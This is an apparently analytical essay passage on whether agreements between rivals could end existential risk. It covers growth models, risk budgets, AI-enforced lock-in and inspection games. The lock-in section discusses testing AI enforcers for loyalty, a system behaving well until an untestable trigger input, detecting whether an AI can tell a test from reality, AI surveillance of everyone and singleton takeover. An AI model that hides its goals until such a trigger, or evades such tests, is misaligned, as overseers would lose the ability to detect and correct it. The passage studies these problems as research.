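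- If γ is greater than 1, the value of the future approaches an upper limit, while the benefit of raising consumption by 1 percent keeps shrinking. The risk has to shrink with it. Because consumption grows exponentially, the risk falls exponentially and is summable.
- If γ is exactly 1, the benefit of raising consumption by 1 percent stays the same, while the value of the future grows steadily. The risk falls as 1/t, which just fails the test.
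- If γ is less than 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow at the same rate. The risk settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature. In their simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year, risk is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall around 2050, and the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. The risk in this example is summable, but a 35 percent chance of catastrophe is too high for existential security in Ord's sense, which requires the total risk to be small.

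Safety is also expensive in this model. The formulas imply that the risk eventually falls by about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Even that slow decline requires the fraction of possible consumption that people enjoy to fall by at least 1.2 percent a year. A century after the turning point, society would be giving up at least 70 percent of what it could consume. People would still be getting richer, but much more slowly than technology allowed.

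Survival also depends on growth. If technology stopped advancing, the risk would stay at a fixed level above zero and catastrophe would be certain in the long run. Slowing growth can also make catastrophe certain. With the simulation's values, technology that grew as a power of time would have to grow faster than t⁵ for survival to remain possible. (This figure corrects a reversed sign in the printed condition.) Thorstad's doubts about endless exponential growth therefore matter here. If growth stopped a thousand years after the turning point, the risk would stay at roughly one in 40,000 a year.

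In the latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high, because growth can speed up technical solutions as well as make people more willing to pay for safety.

This depends on the kind of risk. State risk comes from living with dangerous technology and builds up for as long as the technology exists. Transition risk comes from developing new technology. Stopping development ends transition risk but not state risk. According to a passage from the 2025 text that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, faster experimentation can raise transition risk, so the safest growth rate may be finite. The passage adds that this rate remains positive "as long as there is any state risk at all."

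An agreement that only froze dangerous technology would therefore not end the time of perils if any constant risk remained, even with perfect compliance. It could still be a good way to gain time to improve safeguards.

### Objections to the growth model

Thorstad calls the growth argument one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but *High risk, low reward* raises three objections to it. They concern Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, in which some workers produce consumption goods and others produce safety. In this model, risk rises with consumption and falls with safety.

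Thorstad first objects that consumption is not the main source of danger. It drives climate risk, but people who think existential risk is high worry more about rogue AI and engineered pathogens, which come from advances in technology. Replacing consumption with technology in the equations would not resolve this objection, because technology contributes to both parts of the economy and results proved for consumption may not carry over.

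He also argues that safety work can itself be dangerous. More labor cannot remove the risk of an asteroid impact without new technology to deflect asteroids. But mining companies and armed forces could use the same technology, and they might be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Moving workers and research into safety might therefore increase some risks and fail to reduce others.

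Finally, he objects that real societies do not allocate resources optimally. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather leave the cost to others. Short election cycles and ordinary biases also lead societies to neglect the distant future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote to their 2024 paper that the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are right about the source of the danger, since technology now raises risk directly. They partly answer the objection about allocation, because the risk still becomes summable when the planner discounts the future heavily. The objection about safety work is harder to dismiss. The model assumes that β is greater than α, which means society can always buy enough safety to outpace new dangers, and cases like asteroid deflection give reason to doubt this.

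They also show what happens when safety does not respond to wealth. Suppose the risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/t². If technology grows more slowly than t, the total risk over all time is finite and there is some chance of surviving forever, but if it grows faster than t, that chance is zero. The hopeful result therefore depends on safety policy that keeps adjusting to the danger.

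A model with a single planner also leaves out the problem that cooperation is meant to solve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not work out the case of many countries, but their equations allow a rough calculation. Suppose twenty equal countries each cause a twentieth of the risk and consider only what their own people would lose. With the simulation's values, risk would keep rising until at least the late 2130s, and the chance of surviving forever would be under 5 percent, compared with 65 percent under a single planner. The risk would still be summable, because every country would eventually be rich enough to pay for safety out of self-interest. Cooperation here changes how much risk humanity runs before risk starts to fall. Thorstad thought that a twentyfold increase in the priority of safety was far too small to end the time of perils, but in this model it makes a very large difference because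 spending reduces risk so reliably.

Even that calculation leaves out governments' fear of being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) restates the Kuznets result but adds that a force such as lack of coordination could prevent it. A contributor to the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* explains that governments may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, no matter how high consumption is. Growing richer does not remove that fear, and it gives each side more to spend on weapons. Verified agreements might remove it by letting each side see that the other is holding back. If so, growth can't replace cooperation in reducing risk, because the growth argument works only if rivals have already stopped racing.

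## The view that a low and steady rate is enough

Agreements between rivals may only reduce the yearly risk of catastrophe to a low level and hold it there, which makes catastrophe certain if the arrangement runs forever. Defenders of a steady rate reply that the arrangement shouldn't be judged by what would happen if it ran forever. They argue that the future has an end, that an agreement may only need to last until something better replaces it, and that a long future is worth having even if it eventually stops.

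### A budget for a future that ends

Suppose humanity needs to survive for n years and accepts a total risk B over that time. The largest constant yearly risk that stays within the budget is

p = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n),

which is very close to −ln(1 − B)/n when p is small. For a budget of 10 percent, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, so the yearly risk can be at most 0.105 divided by the number of years.

| Length of the future | Largest yearly risk for a 10% total | Largest yearly risk for a 50% total |
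|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 9.5 billion | 1 in 1.4 billion |

The length of the future affects the allowable yearly risk far more than the total risk one accepts. Accepting a 50 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 10 percent allows only about 6.6 times as much yearly risk, while a future a thousand times longer requires a yearly risk a thousand times lower. Michael Aird, who has written on Ord's idea of existential security, gives the example of a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year. If the last stars die in a trillion years, the total risk until then is about 1 percent.

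The invented regime from the opening section, with its total risk of 0.05 percent a year, would use up a 10 percent risk budget in about 210 years. The rate Hellman considers acceptable, one in 100 million a year, adds up to 1 percent over a million years and stays within the 10 percent budget for about 10 million. But over a billion years, it leaves a survival chance of only 0.0045 percent.

Natural hazards alone may use up much of the million-year budget. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts natural risk below one in 870,000 a year. The true figure may be far lower, but at that limit a natural catastrophe would have a 68 percent chance of occurring within a million years, whatever rival governments agreed.

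One contributor to the online discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* compares humanity's existential risk to a person's risk of dying, which may jump during an infection or a shooting and then return to roughly its old level. The contributor finds it hard to believe that the risk would fall to even a tenth of that level. If the comparison holds, humanity could plausibly hope to last around a million years after the perils, but lasting a billion years would require safeguards against nature as well as against rivals.

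### An agreement that lasts until something better comes

An agreement does not have to be safe for a million years if it will have a successor. Suppose that each year brings a chance e that humanity reaches lasting safety and a chance p of catastrophe, and that both never happen in the same year. Then neither happens with probability 1 − e − p, and the next year offers the same chances again. The probability that safety comes first is

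e + (1 − e − p)e + (1 − e − p)²e + … = e/(e + p).

If the annual chance of reaching safety (e) is 2 percent and the annual risk of catastrophe (p) is 0.5 percent, there is an 80 percent chance that safety comes first, and the average wait for one or the other is 40 years. If nothing replaced the agreement, the same 0.5 percent risk would use up a 10 percent risk budget in 21 years.

How low the rate must be now depends on how soon a replacement is likely. To keep the chance of catastrophe at or below 10 percent, the yearly chance of catastrophe, p, can be at most one ninth of the yearly chance of lasting safety, e. The invented regime would meet this standard if e were at least 0.45 percent, which means an average wait of up to 200 years.

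An agreement can also delay the lasting safety that would replace it. Suppose that without an agreement, the annual chances of catastrophe and of reaching lasting safety are both 2 percent, so humanity has even odds of reaching safety first. If a treaty that freezes dangerous research cuts both chances to 0.5 percent, because it also slows the research that would bring lasting safety, the odds are still even. The treaty improves them only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by a larger factor than it slows progress towards safety.

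Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, examines a related trade-off in biology. His time of perils begins when scientific advances let more people engineer deadly viruses. He also reviews evidence that later science could reduce the danger, in which case faster science might shorten humanity's exposure to it. By the formula above, faster science improves the odds only if it raises the yearly chance of reaching safety by a larger factor than it raises the yearly chance of catastrophe.

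Clancy relies on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, half of them subject experts and half "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The experts' median was 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100. That implies a yearly risk of about 0.36 percent between 2030 and 2050 and only 0.05 percent from then to 2100, which looks like a dangerous period that ends. The superforecasters' medians were 0.25, 1.5 and 4 percent, which imply a nearly flat yearly risk of about 0.06 percent before 2050 and 0.05 percent after. This is weak evidence about how the period might end, because medians from separate questions need not match any one person's forecast and a pandemic of this size would fall far short of extinction.

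A larger weakness of the bridge argument is that it depends on the successor providing lasting safety. If the successor only lowers the risk and then needs replacing itself, humanity has to get through another wait. If each wait has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of getting through ten is 11 percent; at 99 percent each, it is 90 percent. Humanity would have a chance of surviving an endless series of waits only if the chances of failure added up to a finite number, which is the condition the steady-rate view was meant to avoid. The argument lowers the standard an agreement has to meet, but it does not explain what lasting safety would be. If no such state is possible, e is zero and the argument fails.

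### Safety as a matter of degree

Perhaps no line separates a dangerous world from a safe one, and a lower steady rate of risk gives humanity a longer and better future. In a report for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, Muñoz Morán measures such gains year by year, using the value of one year like the present as the unit.

In one worked example, the risk is 0.2229 percent a year for a century, which adds up to 20 percent, then 0.01 percent a year until the universe ends after 10,000 years. The expected future is worth about 5,117 years. Halving the risk for only the first five years adds 28.6 years to that.

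If the later risk were ten times lower, at 0.001 percent a year, the future would be worth about 7,630 years and the same action would add about 43 years. Both figures are only about half again as large as before, because no civilization in the example can outlast the universe's 10,000 years. Without that end, a tenfold cut in the later risk would make the future almost ten times as long. A fixed end therefore makes a low rate more acceptable and further improvement less valuable.

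Muñoz Morán also compares four paths that risk could take over time. The table gives the value of cutting risk by 0.01% of its level, in years of present value, assuming every year is worth the same.

| Course of risk | Cut lasts 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0047 | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| One time of perils, then low risk | 0.0089 | 0.088 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
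| Two times of perils, with low risk after each | 0.0073 | 0.073 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0.049 |

A five-year cut in risk is worth about 18 times as much when a time of perils gives way to low risk as when risk stays constant. In these simulations, decaying risk does barely better than constant risk, which implies that the decay is too slow to lengthen the expected future by more than about 5 percent. A falling rate therefore doesn't guarantee a better future than a steady rate that is low enough.

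A second time of perils lowers the value of a cut in risk by only about 25 percent, according to Muñoz Morán, though the figures in the table imply about 18 percent for cuts that last up to 500 years. A cut that lasts 2,000 years is worth more with two dangerous periods than with one, presumably because it reduces the risk in both. This favors durable agreements over those that only get humanity through the present danger.

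But Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures reduce risk for more than 50 years. Political and technological change weakens them, and somebody else might have taken a similar step later anyway. This is an empirical hypothesis with little data behind it. If it is right, governments are unlikely to achieve the agreements described in the columns for 500 and 2,000 years.

The argument from degrees sets no natural threshold, but comparing an agreement with other uses of money can supply one. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, a million dollars can either buy 10,000 years of healthy life for certain or slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity survives, it settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so the value of each year grows until a catastrophe occurs. Spending the money on survival has the higher expected value if the later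 risk of extinction is below about one in 7,400 a year.

Thorstad thinks that settlers would stay on each new planet for about a thousand years before moving on. On that assumption, the later risk has to be below one in 69,000 a year. The invented regime doesn't meet the threshold under either assumption. Both thresholds are still far easier to meet than the billion-year budget, because futures in which humanity lasts a very long time are so valuable that even a small chance of reaching them has high expected value.

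### Risk per century and risk over the whole future

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, mistakenly focus on cumulative risk (the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole future) instead of the risk per century. A cut in cumulative risk that looks tiny can require an enormous cut in the risk per century.

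His main example comes from Bostrom, who imagines a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The multiplication is right if the reduction applies to cumulative risk. But to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to keep existential risk to about 1.8 in a million per century. (The working paper gives 1.6, but the equation yields 1.8.) Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, about a hundred thousand times higher.

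Thorstad adds that people alive today may be able to lower the risk in nearby centuries but have little control over the risk a million centuries from now. He therefore thinks the risk per century is the right thing to study.

Cutting this century's risk lowers the cumulative risk by the size of the cut multiplied by the chance of surviving all later centuries, so the benefit depends on how dangerous those centuries will be. If they are almost perfectly safe, that chance is close to 1 and Bostrom's calculation works even for a cut made only now. If each carries a risk of 0.1 percent, the chance of surviving a billion years is effectively zero. Thorstad's distinction is therefore a good warning against calling a risk low because it sounds low per century, but it does not show that later risk will be high.

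Two replies try to make the safe case likely enough to matter. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10 percent chance that a state of nearly zero risk is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity, after avoiding one catastrophe, would reach that state before another struck. Together these lower the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of about a hundred, which makes little difference if the future could hold as many as 10⁵² people.

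Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, considers the 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction used in the Stern Review on the economics of climate change. At that rate, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds the first figure plausible but the second much too pessimistic, because some dangers, such as the arrival of artificial superintelligence, may come once and then pass, and others may turn out not to exist. He gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When asked in the comments why he chose 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 50, he said it was his subjective judgment.

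The estimated chance of long-term survival depends mostly on how likely lasting safety is judged to be. If lasting safety has a 5 percent chance and the Stern rate applies otherwise, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 5 percent, almost all of it from the possibility of lasting safety. Neither reply gives much reason for its probability. A commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog post also points out that the argument now depends on a technology that can remove nearly all other risks, an assumption fewer people will accept than the original claim that extinction would be a great loss.

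Even if the replies succeed, they show only that preventing catastrophe is worth the effort, not that an agreement has ended the danger. A 5 percent chance of lasting safety can justify spending a great deal on an agreement, even though humanity would still have a 95 percent chance of remaining in peril.

Keeping a rate low for long enough also depends on people not yet born. Thorstad calculates that if the present generation runs a one in ten risk and the target is an average of one in a million, about a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. A single century at 10 percent would likewise use up the whole 10 percent budget. Thorstad argues that each generation would bear only a small part of the harm from extinction and has few ways to monitor or punish later ones. Today's inspectors can watch a rival government, but they cannot make the next century's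 governments keep paying for inspections.

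## The view that automated enforcement could end the risk

Inspectors retire, governments cut budgets and treaties expire, so an agreement that people enforce needs the support of every new generation. On the fourth view, capable enough machines could enforce an agreement without that support and with almost no failures. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the case in detail. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use such AI to build an institution that pursued a chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. One goal on their list is enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction. They mostly argue that this is feasible and say little about whether anyone would want to do it.

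Thorstad's criticism of the time of perils hypothesis does not cover this argument. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he mentions the idea that AI could put civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but sets it aside because the questions it raises would take too much space. His online post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* also criticizes only arguments that do not appeal to AI. He has since argued against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will rapidly design ever more capable successors, and he discusses it in the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. But Finnveden and colleagues assume only roughly human-level AI, so their argument could survive even if he is right about the singularity.

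### Storing a goal without loss

A written treaty can't settle every case its drafters didn't foresee. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing a mind, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI that understands the goal and can judge new situations. The mind is a digital file, so a computer can compare copies of it and repair any that have changed.

Suppose an archive keeps three copies, and each has a one in a million chance of becoming corrupted between one check and the next. At each check, a computer accepts the version that at least two copies share and rewrites the third if it differs. The archive loses the goal only if at least two copies go wrong in the same interval. If p is the chance for one copy, the chance of that is

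3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²,

or three in a trillion. With one check a day, the results for different numbers of copies are:

| Copies | Chance that most fail between two checks | Goal lost within a million years | Within a billion years | Within a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | virtually certain | virtually certain | virtually certain |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 0.11% | 67% | virtually certain |
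| 5 | 1 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 270 million | 1 in 270,000 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10²³ | 1 in 78 trillion | 1 in 78 billion | 1 in 78 million |

Each extra pair of copies makes the error roughly 300,000 times less likely. A single extra copy doesn't help, because two bad copies out of four produce a tie. But if the number of copies is fixed, the risk at each check stays constant. An archive with three copies would last about 900 million years on average but would eventually fail.

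Storage could still pass the finite-sum test with few extra copies. The archive could keep three copies for its first 100,000 years, five until it was 10 billion years old, and two more each time its age grew another 100,000-fold. The chance of ever losing the goal would stay below 0.02 percent.

These figures assume that copies fail independently, but one event might corrupt several at once. Finnveden and colleagues reply that such events are rare and usually easy to notice, as when someone drops a computer or an earthquake hits a building. If an institution kept its copies far apart and replaced them one at a time, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

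### From a stored goal to an enforced one

The institution would apply the goal by starting a fresh copy of the stored mind for each hard case, telling it the facts and asking for a ruling. Whoever summarizes the facts can influence the answer, so several copies would each receive a different summary, with the evidence in a different order, and then discuss their conclusions. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

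Other AI systems would carry out the rulings. They would have to learn about a changing world, and what they learned might alter their goals. The institution could therefore reset them frequently to a state it had already tested. If a job such as engineering research needed long experience, copies that had spent less time on the subject would have to approve each new design.

The institution would also test whether its systems still shared its goal, a process Finnveden and colleagues call verifying loyalty. Testers could place a system in a simulated crisis and watch what it did. If they were at least as capable as the system, they would know which clues might reveal the test and could remove them. They could also examine its internal computations for signs that it was trying to work out whether the situation was real.

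Testers cannot simulate some situations. For example, a system might behave well until somebody showed it the factors of a particular number that the testers could not factor. The system could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers could not find them to run the test. Finnveden and colleagues suggest closely supervising the system whenever an unprecedented input appears and using tools to read its reasoning. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for readable AI could eventually build it, but they acknowledge significant uncertainty.

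Finnveden and colleagues' argument about outsiders starts from an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. It would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. If necessary, it could assign one AI to watch each person. They estimate that in 2022, enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain could be rented for about $10 an hour. For eight billion people, that would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. But they also cite rates at which the price of computing falls between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the annual cost would be about $20 trillion after twenty years. They expect much less surveillance to be enough.

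Natural disasters would pose little threat to such an institution, because it could run on nuclear power while dust blocked the sun. But this shows only that the enforcer would survive. Finnveden and colleagues dismiss biological pandemics partly because AI does not run on biological hardware, yet a pandemic could still kill the people the agreement is supposed to protect.

### One decision-maker or a treaty between rivals

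A dominant institution resembles what *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify, and so could a moral code that everyone had an interest in following and enforcing. A machine in this role might only guarantee security in the background and leave people to govern themselves in other respects.

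Bostrom wants a good singleton because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, including arms races with weapons that could cause extinction. He adds that better surveillance and mind control might make it permanently stable. Under the time of perils hypothesis, that would permanently end the competition producing the danger.

Rival governments might get some of this benefit without merging. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that they could jointly design an AI that embodied a compromise and give it the military means to enforce that compromise. This would address a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from an agreement but neither can trust the other to keep it. MacAskill describes treaties of this kind between two countries, each of which would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs and robots obeyed the treaty.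 He thinks advances in reading neural networks would make this possible, at least in principle.

That requirement weakens the hope that automation can replace inspection. Inspectors can learn a system's goals by reading its network, but only if they have found the data center it runs in. To start the regime safely, each side would need to be confident that the other had no hidden forces, and current proposals for AI agreements still focus on finding chips and data centers. An automated enforcer might get much better at searching once it was running, but until then two rivals would lack the uncontested dominance that Finnveden and colleagues' argument about outsiders depends on.

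The enforcer could start out imperfect. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to hold power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". But if each stage has a 5 percent chance of failure, the yearly risk falls roughly as 1/t, which is slightly too slow for the sum of the yearly risks to be finite. The chance of getting through 17 stages, or 1.3 million years, is then about 42 percent. If the chance of failure instead started at 5 percent and halved at every stage, the government would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever.

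### Drift and flaws at the start

Error correction ensures that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, but as Finnveden and colleagues point out, it does not protect against changes that come from correct processing, such as an AI learning something that alters its goals. A goal also depends on concepts whose meaning can shift. An AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction must decide whether the ban covers a new machine that makes both medicines and pathogens, and preserving the rule perfectly may not settle that question.

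Suppose the institution faces a hundred such cases a century, and each carries a one in 100,000 chance of a ruling that leads to catastrophe. The risk is then about 0.1 percent a century, and extra copies in the archive do not lower it. Consulting more judges would help if their errors were random, but judges that start from the same stored mind may make the same mistake.

The risk would fall if new cases became rarer. An institution that feared drift could refuse to investigate dangerous ideas, or halt technological and social change. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while stagnating completely. But stagnation might also stop it from leaving Earth before the sun makes the planet uninhabitable. A society that stops inquiry also loses the chance to discover that its rules are wrong.

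A flaw in the original AI is a different problem, because the archive would preserve it along with everything else. Finnveden and colleagues recognize that nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI the goals its designers intend, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It could use human-level AI, accept slow and expensive methods, and tolerate small errors, since an AI enforcing a weapons ban need not judge every borderline case as its makers would.

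Unlike drift, an original flaw adds a limited amount to the total risk, however long the institution lasts. If there is a 5 percent chance that the first version contains a fatal flaw, this source adds at most 5 percentage points. That is compatible with the finite-sum condition, though 5 percent would be a large share of any acceptable total risk for the whole future. Recurring errors of interpretation are the greater obstacle to surviving forever.

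Finnveden and colleagues make similar distinctions. They call their arguments about storing information and preventing outside disruption solid, and those about giving AI the right goals and preserving them somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. Their main uncertainty about human opponents is whether a cyberattack could do worldwide damage to a highly centralized system. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

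The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change, and software can last indefinitely but "consistently rots." He also doubts that one power will take over the world, because the only scenario he thinks could remotely achieve this is a sudden leap in the ability of a single AI, which he considers unlikely. Even a power that dominated Earth, he argues, would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

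The comparison with firms is weak against Finnveden and colleagues' design, because no firm can restart its founders and ask whether it has strayed. The comparison with software is stronger, because programs often stop working when the world around them changes, and an enforcer would have the same difficulty applying an old goal to new circumstances. Hanson's doubts about a takeover weaken predictions that lock-in will happen, but not the claim that it would be feasible if most of the world's powers agreed to it. The two sides largely agree about aliens, and a billion safe years would satisfy almost anyone except those who demand survival forever.

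### A bad order that lasts

An enforcer that never failed could itself be an existential catastrophe, since Bostrom's definition includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He warns that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket." When an ordinary state becomes tyrannical or stagnates, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and better societies nearby may inspire reform. A singleton has no neighbors, so it could not be corrected in these ways, though a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within itself.

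MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are also unusually likely to be cruel. A ruler who could design the next generation to approve of the regime might not even need surveillance.

The total risk should therefore include the chance that automated enforcement makes a bad order permanent. Suppose an automated regime would remove all other dangers but had a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Under the hypothetical inspection regime, where the risk is 0.05 percent a year, waiting 20 years before automating would add about 1 percentage point of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of tyranny from 10 percent to 9 percent or lower.

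One way to reduce the danger is to leave the agreement open to change. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But then the agreement could again lapse. If voters had a one in 10,000 chance each year of repealing a weapons ban, the ban would last 10,000 years on average, no matter how reliably machines enforced it until then.

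The parties could instead make only the weapons ban permanent and leave everything else to later generations. This would limit the damage from a mistake, but MacAskill thinks even a commitment to minimal moral norms could lead to more extensive lock-in. Hanson worries that MacAskill's own proposals could also lead to lock-in, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations might fix its own values in place.

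## Whether imperfect detection still deters cheating

Imperfect inspections can still deter cheating, because a government may decide never to cheat if inspectors are likely enough to catch it. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) separates arms-control inspections from quality control because violations are deliberate, whereas defects are random. The strict view compares a missed violation to the bullet in Hellman's revolver and concludes that if inspectors sometimes miss cheating, a catastrophic violation will eventually get past them. That conclusion assumes that governments keep trying to cheat, so it doesn't hold if they are deterred.

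Inspection games model this situation mathematically. An inspector with limited resources checks whether another party keeps its obligations, and that party may gain by breaking them. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to the arms-control problems of the 1960s.

### The detection threshold

Suppose a government gains G if it cheats and inspectors miss it, loses L if they catch it, and gets zero if it complies. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

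p > G/(G + L).

For example, suppose a secret weapon is worth 10 to a government, which would lose 40 if caught. Cheating then brings an average loss if the chance of detection is above 10/50, or 20 percent. At 90 percent detection, the average loss is 35. Inspectors who missed half of all violations would still deter this government, because its average loss would be 15. The threshold rises as the loss shrinks relative to the gain. It is 50 percent if the two are equal, and 90 percent if the loss is only a ninth of the gain.

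Deterrence depends on the chance of detection over the whole violation. If a secret program takes five years and inspectors have an independent 20 percent chance of finding it each year, they have a 67 percent chance of finding it before it finishes.

Delay can matter as much as detection. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's games, inspectors always discover a violation at the end of four intervals, and the cheater gains a fixed amount for each interval of concealment. The inspectors can also make one earlier surprise visit. If that visit never misses a violation, a penalty of about 1.8 times the gain per interval is enough to deter cheating. The penalty has to be about 2.7 times the gain if the visit misses half of all violations, and 4 times if it misses all of them. In this game, a penalty a little more than twice as large therefore makes up for a visit that detects nothing.

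### Why violations persist unless the inspector commits first

The threshold calculation takes the chance of detection as given, but inspectors also respond to incentives. Suppose an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, a missed violation lowers it by 150 and a detected one by 50. An inspection always detects a violation if there is one, and the other government has the same gain of 10 and loss of 40 as before.

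If the government never cheated, the inspector would save money by staying home, and then the government would cheat. So in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, both act unpredictably. The inspector visits in 20 percent of years, just enough to make cheating no better than complying. The government cheats in 1 percent of years, because an inspection that costs 1 and saves 100 when there is a violation breaks even at that rate.

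Raising the penalty doesn't reduce cheating. If the loss rises tenfold to 400, the inspector needs to visit in only 2.4 percent of years, and the government still cheats in 1 percent of years. Spengler, of the University of York, credits this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who used it against the economist Gary Becker's case for combining the highest penalties with the least detection effort. Becker's advice works when the chance of detection is fixed, but inspectors inspect less when they expect less cheating.

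The violations disappear if the inspector commits to a policy first, as in Maschler (1966), *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, where the inspector announces its strategy in advance. The other side cannot respond by threatening to cheat, because it has already promised not to. In this example, if the inspector commits to visiting in slightly more than 20 percent of years, chosen at random, the government does worse on average by cheating, so it complies. Both sides know the odds but not which years will be drawn.

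| How the inspector decides | Loss if caught | Years with an inspection | Years with a violation | Inspector's average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year by year | 40 | 20% | 1% | 1.5 |
| Year by year | 400 | 2.4% | 1% | 1.5 |
| Announced in advance | 40 | just over 20% | none | 0.2 |
| Announced in advance | 400 | just over 2.4% | none | 0.02 |

The inspector visits about as often either way, but it can no longer cut back when it expects honesty, so the government has no reason to cheat now and then.

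The inspector's commitment to inspect with a given probability has to be credible. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) imagines a roulette wheel that decides whether an inspection takes place, with odds the other side can verify. A treaty that fixes the inspection budget can also make the commitment credible. Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons and has a fixed budget for particular facilities or states. But a long run of clean reports makes that budget look wasteful, and the governments that pay for it can cut it.

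In practice, inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, according to *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of the textbook *Compliance Quantified*. This could be because inspections deter cheating or because most parties never wanted to cheat.

### Inspections that run out

Even a commitment may not fully deter cheating if the inspector has a limited number of visits. In the RAND Corporation study *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

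In von Stengel's version, the other party can count the visits. If the inspector commits to the best random schedule, that party complies for as long as any visits remain and cheats once they run out. Suppose a treaty allows a certain number of inspections over twelve months, with at most one a month, and each inspection catches any violation under way that month. By von Stengel's formulas, the chance that a violation occurs during the year is:

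| Inspections allowed | Loss equal to the gain | Loss four times the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 69% |
| 3 | 55% | 22% |
| 6 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 9 | 1.4% | 0.001% |

A larger loss helps because the inspector can visit less often early in the year and save more inspections for later. But with six inspections and a loss four times the gain, the chance of a violation is still 0.8 percent a year, or 54 percent over a century. An inspector who decided whether to visit each month by tossing a coin would also average six visits a year, but would never run out of inspections. The chance of detection would be 50 percent every month, well above the 20 percent threshold, so cheating would never be worthwhile. The violations in the table come from the quota, so the parties could eliminate them by agreeing on the monthly odds of a visit instead of the number of visits.

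### What deterrence leaves over

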